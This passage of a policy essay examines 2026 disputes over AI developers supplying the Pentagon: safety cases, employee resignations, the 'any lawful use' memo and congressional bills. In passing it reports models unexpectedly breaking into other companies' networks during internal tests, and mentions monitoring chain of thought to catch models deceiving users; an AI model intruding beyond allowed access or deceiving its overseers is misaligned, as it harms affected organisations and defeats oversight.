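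Feakins and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider research on safety cases for frontier AI. They found that researchers mostly write these cases about finished models and argue that a model is safe to release because tests have not shown it doing anything dangerous. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork for approving what people have already built. They still credit the research with rigorous testing methods and think researchers could repair it by assessing risks from the start of development. The agreement between the two papers carries some weight, though both come from the same discipline, and Khlaaf and Myers West cite earlier work by Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors on the 2026 paper.

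Khlaaf and Myers West fear that this vocabulary will mislead "duty holders", the defence term for officials responsible for managing a risk. An official who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the standard the term implies. In 2025, Anthropic claimed that its safety testing suited Claude to sensitive national security work. That claim came close to inviting this mistake, because it offered general tests as a qualification for particular uses. The danger is plausible, but Khlaaf and Myers West give no example of an official who was misled or a system that the Pentagon approved because of a borrowed term.

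### What a developer could answer

A developer could say that the criticism mistakes the purpose of its safety framework. These frameworks mainly address catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers do not present them as certification for military equipment. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a frontier safety framework to work like MIL-STD-882, but a developer who makes it concedes most of what Khlaaf and Myers West want to establish. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the jobs that Claude already did for national security agencies. If the framework doesn't cover errors in those jobs, it is no evidence that Claude does them more safely than a rival's model would. The developer's care still helps guard against the misuse of biology, but that benefit is narrower than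 the one claimed in the participation argument.

Another possible answer is that the buyer and the integrator, the company that builds the finished system, are responsible for showing that the system is safe. Palantir is the integrator for Maven. A steelmaker doesn't certify the bridge, and Anthropic or OpenAI can't know every condition in which an officer will use its model. This division of labour is right, but it makes safety depend chiefly on how well Palantir and the Pentagon test the system. A careful developer would then improve military AI mainly by giving the testers what they need.

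The testers would need a lot of information from the developer. If a safety case has to cover the whole life of a system, as Feakins and colleagues say, some of the evidence concerns how the developer trained the model, which the integrator did not see. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the commercial and military versions are not properly separate, so an attacker who tampers with the data or software behind the commercial model may also compromise the military one. The developer's commercial secrecy and the military's classification rules make this harder for an outsider to check.

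Khlaaf has also asked for evaluators who are independent of the companies. In February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards defence, she called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" and warned that superficial checks could clear systems before they were ready. According to the AI Now Institute, she argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do. Her demands are in some tension, because independent evaluators would still depend on the developers for information. This could work if the developers had to hand over their records and somebody else made the judgement.

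Unlike the other companies, Anthropic can answer that it lost its place at the Pentagon partly because it considered its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West ask for this sort of judgement about a specific use. In making it, Anthropic concedes that a model can do well in general and still be unfit for a particular military job. However, Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be or what tests would show it, and he did not give a comparable assessment of the uses that Anthropic accepts.

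In a statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, Khlaaf used this answer against the company. She argued that the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is often a person who approves the machine's suggestions, and that people tend to trust those suggestions. She concluded that if Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it is also too unreliable for decision support. She said the same of the drone-swarm technology that, by her account, Anthropic had made proposals for.

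Her conclusion doesn't follow in every case. A model that is wrong one time in twenty would be a terrible weapon, but it could be a useful assistant to an analyst who checks its answers against the original documents. Its safety would depend on how often the analyst checks and which errors the analyst catches. Anthropic's position depends on those checks working, and Amodei offers no evidence in his statement that they do.

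An incident from the war with Iran shows how the checks can fail. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war", a remark that Ruberry (2026) also quoted in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. The model was used for decision support, with people in charge, and no autonomous weapon was involved. However, one false report isn't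 enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require knowing how many reports analysts had written with the same tools and how many of them were wrong.

Khlaaf wrote that generative models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but she did not tie the number to any military task, so it has the same weakness as a general benchmark score. When the AI Now Institute released the 2025 paper, she said that the industry's vague claims of capability "fail to meet even the most basic safety thresholds". It would be more accurate to say that nobody has published evidence showing whether the models meet those thresholds.

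### Would the Pentagon have been stricter without them?

Khlaaf and Myers West blame the developers for lowering the standard. That claim requires that the Pentagon would have tested language models more strictly if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed away or described their work differently, and the paper does not show this.

In 2023 the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial language models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The Pentagon later bought the models anyway, under large contracts. Khlaaf and Myers West add that a Pentagon task force on generative AI chose general capability tests over traditional safety methods. These events give the objection only slight support, because one would also expect them if political and military leaders simply wanted AI quickly. In February 2025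 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers made such a remark possible by attaching the word "safety" to speculative dangers. It seems at least as likely that Vance's government was impatient with safety under any definition.

The Pentagon's testing rules probably don't cover a language model that helps a planner, but this gap is also older than its contracts with these companies. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, a year before OpenAI dropped its ban on military work. Armed forces can also neglect testing when no frontier developer is involved. Israel's military relied on the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel despite known errors, and neither system came from a frontier developer with a safety framework.

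Starr's method is also hard to apply to war because weapons, unlike reactors, are meant to harm certain people, and most of those at risk from an American strike have no vote in American elections. Khlaaf and Myers West recognize the problem. They say that setting any threshold requires deciding "to whom safety is afforded", and they want legislatures, courts and civil society to help set it. But they propose no number for any military use. They accept that agreeing on one could take years or decades, and the Pentagon will not wait that long before using AI.

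A commander might reasonably ask whether staff make fewer deadly mistakes with the model than without it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to examine how a model fails as well as how often. A single fault in a model could, for example, put the same error into thousands of target files, whereas human errors would vary. But the comparison with human performance still matters, because if a tested combination of staff and model killed fewer civilians than the staff alone, refusing to use it would mean more civilian deaths, even if it fell short of a threshold borrowed from nuclear engineering. To make that argument honestly, the Pentagon would have to measure the results with and without the model.

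One of the paper's technical claims is out of date because of progress in AI. In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and doubted that such models could handle the surprises of war. Khlaaf repeated the point in milder terms in her statement on the Pentagon negotiations. Whatever their flaws, newer models can cope with some new situations. They have solved research problems that nobody had solved before, so they can't have copied the answers from their training data. Biddle also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests.

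Those break-ins also support the engineers' wider point, since the companies that built the models and set up the tests did not foresee what the models would do. Success on hard research problems is also a poor guide to how reliably a model will identify targets. A model can try a mathematical problem many times, and a computer can check the proof, but a planner with a blurred image of a building may have no way to check the model's answer before the strike. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes, but the planner can't work out from its capability how many it will still make. To show that it misses fewer than one protected site in a thousand, someone would still have to run about 3,000 representative trials without a failure.

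## The objection that taking part lends legitimacy

Some critics would object to a careful developer supplying the model even if the Pentagon ran those 3,000 trials without a failure. They include the developers' employees, campaigners against autonomous weapons, scholars of military technology, and researchers in the AI safety community, a loose network that works on keeping advanced AI under human control.

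The objection combines a causal claim with a moral one. The causal claim is that a company's reputation for care leads officials, staff and the public to accept military uses they would otherwise have questioned. The moral claim is that a company that supplies a wrongful use is complicit in it, whatever would have happened otherwise, just as a chemist who knowingly sells poison to a murderer isn't excused because the shop next door also stocks it. If the Pentagon would have bought much the same model from xAI, to the same public reaction, that would refute the causal claim but not the moral one.

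Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, made both claims about Google's work for Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that her company was complicit in what she calls a genocide, and that by accepting this, she and her colleagues were "legitimizing what has been tested in Gaza to become the standard". She now describes her own project, which aimed to reduce energy use on the electricity grid, as "building the nice face of the devil".

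### How a good reputation could do harm

A legislator who can't evaluate a language model may take the supplier's name as a sign that somebody competent has evaluated it. An engineer with doubts may stay because her employer has published principles. Each company that signs also makes it easier for the next one to sign. When Google agreed to classified work in April 2026, its spokesperson said the company was proud to join "a broad consortium of leading AI labs", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

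In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous DeepMind researcher said that such deals could make it normal to give the Pentagon powerful AI with few constraints, and that these would be hard to tighten later. The researcher suspected that Google hoped people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI's agreement. Google's deal did attract less scrutiny than OpenAI's, although legal experts thought its terms were more permissive.

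That is what the causal claim predicts, but there are other explanations, such as public fatigue or Google's silence about the deal. The reaction to OpenAI is evidence against the claim, because many people objected to its agreement despite its talk of safety. The agreement led to customer boycotts and a resignation, and Altman apologized for how it was done.

A supplier's reputation for care could plausibly make officials or the public more willing to accept a military system, but nobody in this dispute seems to have measured the effect. Neither Goodfriend, whose reading of the contracts is discussed below, nor the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner cites a survey or experiment that shows it. A researcher could test for it by describing the same military system to several groups of legislators or voters, changing only the supplier and its safety record, and asking whether they would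 approve the system.

Critics then argue that a company with a contract becomes less willing to object. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge and Harvard who studies how data and machine learning affect war, read the contracts that The Intercept obtained and was struck that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. In her view, this closeness "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits", because the companies were proclaiming red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems".

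The contracts do show a close relationship. All four companies agreed to refine their models for military problems in areas including autonomous systems. A February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. But an "autonomous system" may be an unarmed drone or a software agent, so the phrase doesn't prove that a company broke its own rule. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

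A contract also does not reliably keep a company from objecting. Anthropic and Google had similar contracts in 2025, and when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", Anthropic refused and Google accepted. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes a memo in which he had predicted that Google would give in because it had many other government contracts and was exposed to antitrust cases. If he is right, Google would have depended on the government's goodwill even without this contract.

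A contract can also prevent a company from acting on its objections. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel's public bodies. Breese reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down the services or denying them to a particular part of the government. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

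Secrecy is the last part of the mechanism, because it keeps outsiders from checking whether the reputation is deserved. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the Pentagon's amended contract with OpenAI. Google did not announce its classified deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. Google employees also sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. In November 2026, after Liguori had spoken out anyway, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the agreement against people who criticize the company after leaving.

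Turner also raises a worry particular to AI safety researchers, who rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to catch it deceiving its users. He argues that Google can't read this reasoning on an isolated classified network, and that by default the military won't have people trained to read it. He is partly guessing about how Google installs the model, and he hopes the military will develop the expertise.

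Any supplier's classified work would be secret, including xAI's, but if people trust the company, they may accept its reputation in place of the evidence they can't see.

### When a supplier shares the blame

A charge of complicity holds only if the use is wrong, the supplier contributes to it, and the supplier knows or has good reason to expect it. The last two conditions are hard to judge for general-purpose models, because a developer may not learn whether its model summarized a weather report or ranked targets. Turner writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and thinks ignorance is no defence for a company that signed away its say over how its model is used.

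Turner applies this to a 2018 pledge organized by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. Google DeepMind signed it, as did its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner concludes that they could not honestly keep the pledge and stay silently at Google once it had sold its AI to a military that wants such weapons and may use the AI for any lawful purpose. A signer could answer that failing to prohibit a use is not the same as supporting it, but that answer gets weaker as the use becomes more likely.

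The campaigners' public commitments are more about a kind of weapon than about the companies that supply armed forces. In September 2025 more than 300 people, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a call for an international agreement to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Someone can support such an agreement and still want Anthropic to sell intelligence-analysis software to the Pentagon.

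Turner says Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at a conference in February 2026. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs, had promised to poll its members on a statement of support, but Turner says neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Bengio's office told Turner it would not make a statement and gave no reason.

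### What the staff asked for

In late February, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its two exclusions, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Axios counted more than 200 signatures on February 27 (*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by March 10 there were nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026).

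Turner organized a separate petition asking Dean to stand up for the same limits at Google. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports more than 100 signatures, while Turner says there were about 250. The petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, and Turner later regretted asking for so little. Neither the petition nor the open letter asked a company to give up military work.

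In an April 27 letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees went further and urged the company to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The Next Web counted more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. By early May the total had reached about a thousand, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) quoted the signers as writing that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses.

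The employees' main practical reason was that Google would be unable to monitor its AI on a classified network. They also warned that a wrong decision could do "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation, eWeek reported. Critics who make the legitimacy argument have a different fear, that a respected company makes the military's conduct look better. Both effects could happen, and a company worried about its reputation has a reason to press for limits. Google signed anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

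A few people resigned, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division until March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but said OpenAI had announced its Pentagon agreement before defining the guardrails well enough, according to Michigan Public (2026). She called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*.

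Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, announced his resignation the same month in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (2026). His reasons included the company's growing ties to the US military and its retreat from environmental commitments, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). Dean had also left by August, but Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

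Two more DeepMind employees followed in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak to deploy AI safely in classified settings and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used it. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Liguori's objection was broader. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she did not want to help kill people or build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

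Kalinowski and Kirsch were asking for better control of military AI, so a developer with strong, verifiable limits might have kept them, though probably not Liguori.

### Is refusal any better?

Defenders of taking part can reply that refusing is also good for a reputation. Anthropic won the public support of hundreds of its rivals' employees by insisting on two exclusions that, by its own account, had not held back the military's use of Claude. But it also lost its place at the Pentagon. Turner was unemployed when he published his essay, and Liguori risked a lawsuit. These sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't show that refusing made anyone safer.

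The reply is stronger against the February demands, which asked for limits on use, than against the April demand, which asked for no classified work. A company can appear to accept limits by signing a weak clause. OpenAI said its agreement protected the same red lines as Anthropic's, and Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, wording that lawyers consider unenforceable. A promise to do no classified work is harder to fake, because outsiders can discover a contract more easily than they can discover how a model is used on a secret network.

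Another reply is that concerned employees can do more by staying. The people who signed the letters were doing that, and Liguori still sees value in fighting from the inside. Hassabis, at the top of the company, holds a similar view. According to Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis told his biographer that he had once wanted safety guarantees that didn't depend on trust, but had settled for a seat "at the table".

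Turner's campaign is the most detailed test of this reply. His 25-page proposal would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have reviewed contracts, and any delay would have been limited to ten days. If executives overrode the body, all the company's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment, and Google signed a few weeks later.

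The campaign had some effect outside Google. Turner recruited Dean and several colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the brief had added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of a deal. But the employees won no binding terms. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that staff have less leverage than in 2018, because of layoffs and because Google has closed many of the internal channels they used to organize.

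Turner concludes that taking part to gain influence doesn't work. He reasons that if Dean or Hassabis had used their full influence, the deal would contain at least one binding provision. This inference is weak, since he also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. The deal's weak terms may show only that the Pentagon wouldn't accept stronger ones. In that case the test was whether Google would turn down the deal, and it didn't. Turner's stronger argument is that when people pledge not to support a weapon and then stay silent as their company drops its limits, negotiators learn to ignore their next pledge. A reputation for caution then no longer gives the developer any influence over the customer, even if it still reassures the public.

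On AI safety forums, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the fate of DeepMind's original condition against military use "a cautionary tale". Readers of Turner's essay were mostly sympathetic, but a moderator wondered whether it was partly a "social move", because it criticizes named people for not acting. Another reader replied that Turner could not have explained his moral reasoning without stating strong opinions about Google.

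The last reply is that democracies have legitimate defensive needs, and most of these critics agree. Kalinowski said so when she resigned, and the February letter's demands would allow most military work. Turner did not think that refusing every classified contract was the right limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none. Liguori disagrees more deeply, because she expects that racing to deploy AI agents "in this society and historical moment" will do more harm than good. A list of useful defensive applications would not answer her objection.

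The April demand would require Google to give up the most, because refusing all classified work would rule out an AI system that helps detect incoming missiles as well as one that picks targets for assassination. Its signers could defend this by pointing out that Google can't tell the two apart once its model is on a secret network. That reason for refusing everything would be much weaker if a cleared inspector could see how the military used the model and report violations to someone able to stop them.

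## The view that companies should not set the terms

Some people think AI companies shouldn't influence how the military uses their models. Supporters of the participation argument want careful developers to have that influence, and many of their critics object that developers have too little of it. The Pentagon argues that elected governments answer for the use of force and that a supplier must not overrule them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, agrees that companies shouldn't set the rules, but he wants Congress to write them rather than the defense secretary.

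### Who answers for the use of force

If an American strike kills civilians, Congress can question the defense secretary and cut the budget, and voters can remove the president, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) compares Anthropic with an aircraft maker, arguing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then tell it which missions the plane could fly.

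The comparison with Lockheed fits Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, which is a judgement about the mission itself, better than its ban on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's main reason for the weapons ban is that today's models aren't reliable enough, which makes it similar to the limits Lockheed gives its customers on how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly. But a manufacturer can warn about reliability without having a veto. It can print the limit in the manual and let the air force decide whether to exceed it in an emergency.

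The Pentagon also has a practical worry that a supplier with a veto could fail a commander in the middle of an operation. This becomes more serious as the military relies more on AI. A targeting cell of 20 people that uses AI to do the work of 2,000 can't go back to doing it by hand overnight. However, the danger comes from a model that refuses a legitimate request, or from a supplier that withdraws its model or tightens a filter at a bad moment, rather than from a contract clause, which doesn't switch anything off. OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company runs and updates the safeguards itself, seems more exposed to this danger than a written exclusion. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disruption, which answers part of the worry, but another supplier might not do the same.

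Accountability to voters has limits too. The people abroad who are most at risk from American strikes can't vote in American elections, and accountability works poorly when the government keeps the relevant facts secret. These are reasons to want some check on the Pentagon, but they don't show that a company should provide it.

### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the Pentagon's position into orders on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memo to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

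Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects to lead the effort. One is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level.

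Hegseth's orders about suppliers' terms come near the end, in a passage where he promises "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. In the same passage he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and gave the department 90 days to establish benchmarks of objectivity. He set no comparable deadline for measuring how often models make mistakes in military work.

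Hegseth argued for speed because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification, where these delay experiments and fielding. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

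Hegseth does not estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the use. Getting a supply-planning tool a year late could do more harm than its errors would, but a targeting aid that arrives early with an unknown error rate could cause deaths that a slower introduction would have prevented. A single ruling for both is hard to defend. It is also hard to see how testers could run thousands of representative trials on each new model within 30 days.

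The power to waive requirements weakens the Pentagon's argument. "Any lawful use" relies partly on Pentagon policy to limit the military, and Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute. Hegseth did not mention the directive in the memo, but the board's authority, read literally, could extend to parts of it. The Pentagon would then be deciding which of its own limits to keep while removing those set by its suppliers.

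Hegseth also told programme managers to require modular designs, so that the military can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This would address the fear of a supplier's veto more directly, because a commander who can switch from one company's model to another's is less exposed to either company's decisions. If modular design works, the Pentagon has less need to make every supplier accept the same terms.

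Officials say they don't want the uses that Anthropic ruled out. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. According to a report carried by Newswav, the Pentagon maintains it already complies with the limits some senators want to put into law.

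If so, Anthropic's conditions would have barely restricted the Pentagon, which must mainly object to a supplier setting them. That position is consistent, but Parnell's assurance covers less than it might seem to. Whether surveillance is illegal depends on how the government gets its information, and it can legally buy a great deal. The Pentagon's directive defines a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch as autonomous, but a person is still "involved" if an operator launches it. A spokesman's statement of what the department wants also does not bind the next defense secretary.

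### Why Congress instead of a contract

Rozenshtein published his essay on February 20, a week before Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. He thinks Anthropic's red lines are a plausible starting point, and he doesn't trust the Trump administration to stay within the law. Even so, he asks readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 that uses xAI's models. If xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, he argues, that administration should be able to drop the company. People who welcome Anthropic's conditions because they agree with them would have to accept xAI's as well.

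Under Rozenshtein's rule for a single sale, a company may insist on conditions, the government may buy elsewhere, and neither may force the other. He argued that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would break this rule, because it would punish the company beyond the loss of a contract. But even a fair negotiation wouldn't produce a good rule for the whole military. He expected the government to get AI without the restrictions from another supplier, and he argued that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president.

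The developers' history supports this view. OpenAI's managers dropped its ban on military use, and Google's dropped its pledge on weapons, without needing anyone's vote. Congress can also weaken its rules, for instance in the defence bill it passes every year, but its members have to do so in public and then face voters.

This argument also counts against the Pentagon, which has been making policy through its contracts. It is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes how the Pentagon's contract requirements can become rules in practice well beyond the military. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that the government needs the AI companies but was "trying to jam a lot of policy" into its dealings with them.

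The "any lawful use" standard began to spread to civilian agencies. On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause. It would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. GSA issued a narrower version on June 17. Its new title refers to safeguarding data within language models instead of safeguarding AI systems in general, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the retreat from the broad licence among the new protections for contractors.

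The clause was still only a proposal on August 3, 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. So the Pentagon's standard does not automatically become everyone's. But GSA proposed a licence that would have made a far-reaching change to the government's rights, then withdrew it within about three months. Congress voted on neither step, and GSA could bring the licence back just as easily.

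### What Congress has proposed

In March, Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the two issues in the Anthropic dispute, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Several other Democrats wrote their own bills, and some of their language went into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

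| Proposal | Main limits | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March 17) | Launching nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons | Still in committee at the end of August |
| Schiff's bill | Autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance | Introduced separately |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June 2) | Targeting or launching nuclear weapons, mass domestic surveillance, offensive fully autonomous weapons | Introduced; the Senate defence bill lacks its ban on nuclear targeting |
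| Coons–Reed bill (June 8) | Human responsibility for force, testing and review of autonomous weapons | Forms most of the AI language in the Senate defence bill |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Human authority over lethal force | Large parts are in the Senate defence bill |
| Senate defence bill | Combines Coons–Reed with parts of Kelly–Subramanyam | Through committee on June 10; not yet law |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill shows in detail what a legal limit could look like. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon also couldn't use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, "regardless of the origin of the data used". The defense secretary could not waive either limit. The bill restricts only the Department of Defense, so it would cover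 the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, but not the FBI or the CIA.

Slotkin's rule on weapons is weaker than her description of it. According to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The bill's text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". This adds supervision to the directive's undefined phrase but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In extraordinary circumstances, the defense secretary could also waive the rule for up to a year at a time.

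To get that waiver, the secretary would have to certify in writing that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result the commander did not intend than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. The secretary would also have to notify Congress within five days and include test results. The Pentagon would need a documented error rate for its own operators to make the comparison. If that rate were 1% of engagements, showing with 95% confidence that the weapon's rate is lower would take about 300 realistic trials without a failure, though Slotkin doesn't specify a confidence level.

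This would give Khlaaf and Myers West part of what they asked for, a risk threshold set by elected representatives. They would object to using human performance as the standard. But the threshold would be a more definite test than the directive's "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements.

NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that, before the Senate Armed Services Committee met in June, Slotkin expected it to include her bill in its basic text and took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. The committee instead relied mainly on the bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted that language, so legal rules for military AI have some support in both parties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the result.

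The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. The text would also require systems to record how they selected targets and to let operators supervise, interrupt and manually control them. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds, would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts.

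*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's amendment as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The final wording gives commanders "ultimate human responsibility", which may require only that someone take the blame afterwards. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It banned AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office had already listed choosing nuclear targets among the uses her bill would prohibit (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026).

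Some advocates want to replace the word "appropriate" with a number. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has called for a "five-second rule" to give operators time to think before they approve an attack. Courts and inspectors could at least apply such a rule. Five seconds might be enough time to judge an incoming missile, but not to find out that a building on an old map is now a school.

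None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill on July 14 for reasons unrelated to AI. They objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Williams (2026) in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

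On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that could combine the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open after December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune thought the defence bill could pass this way, but that the two parties had not agreed on military funding or limits on the war. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, the new Congress will have to start again.

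### When the law lags behind

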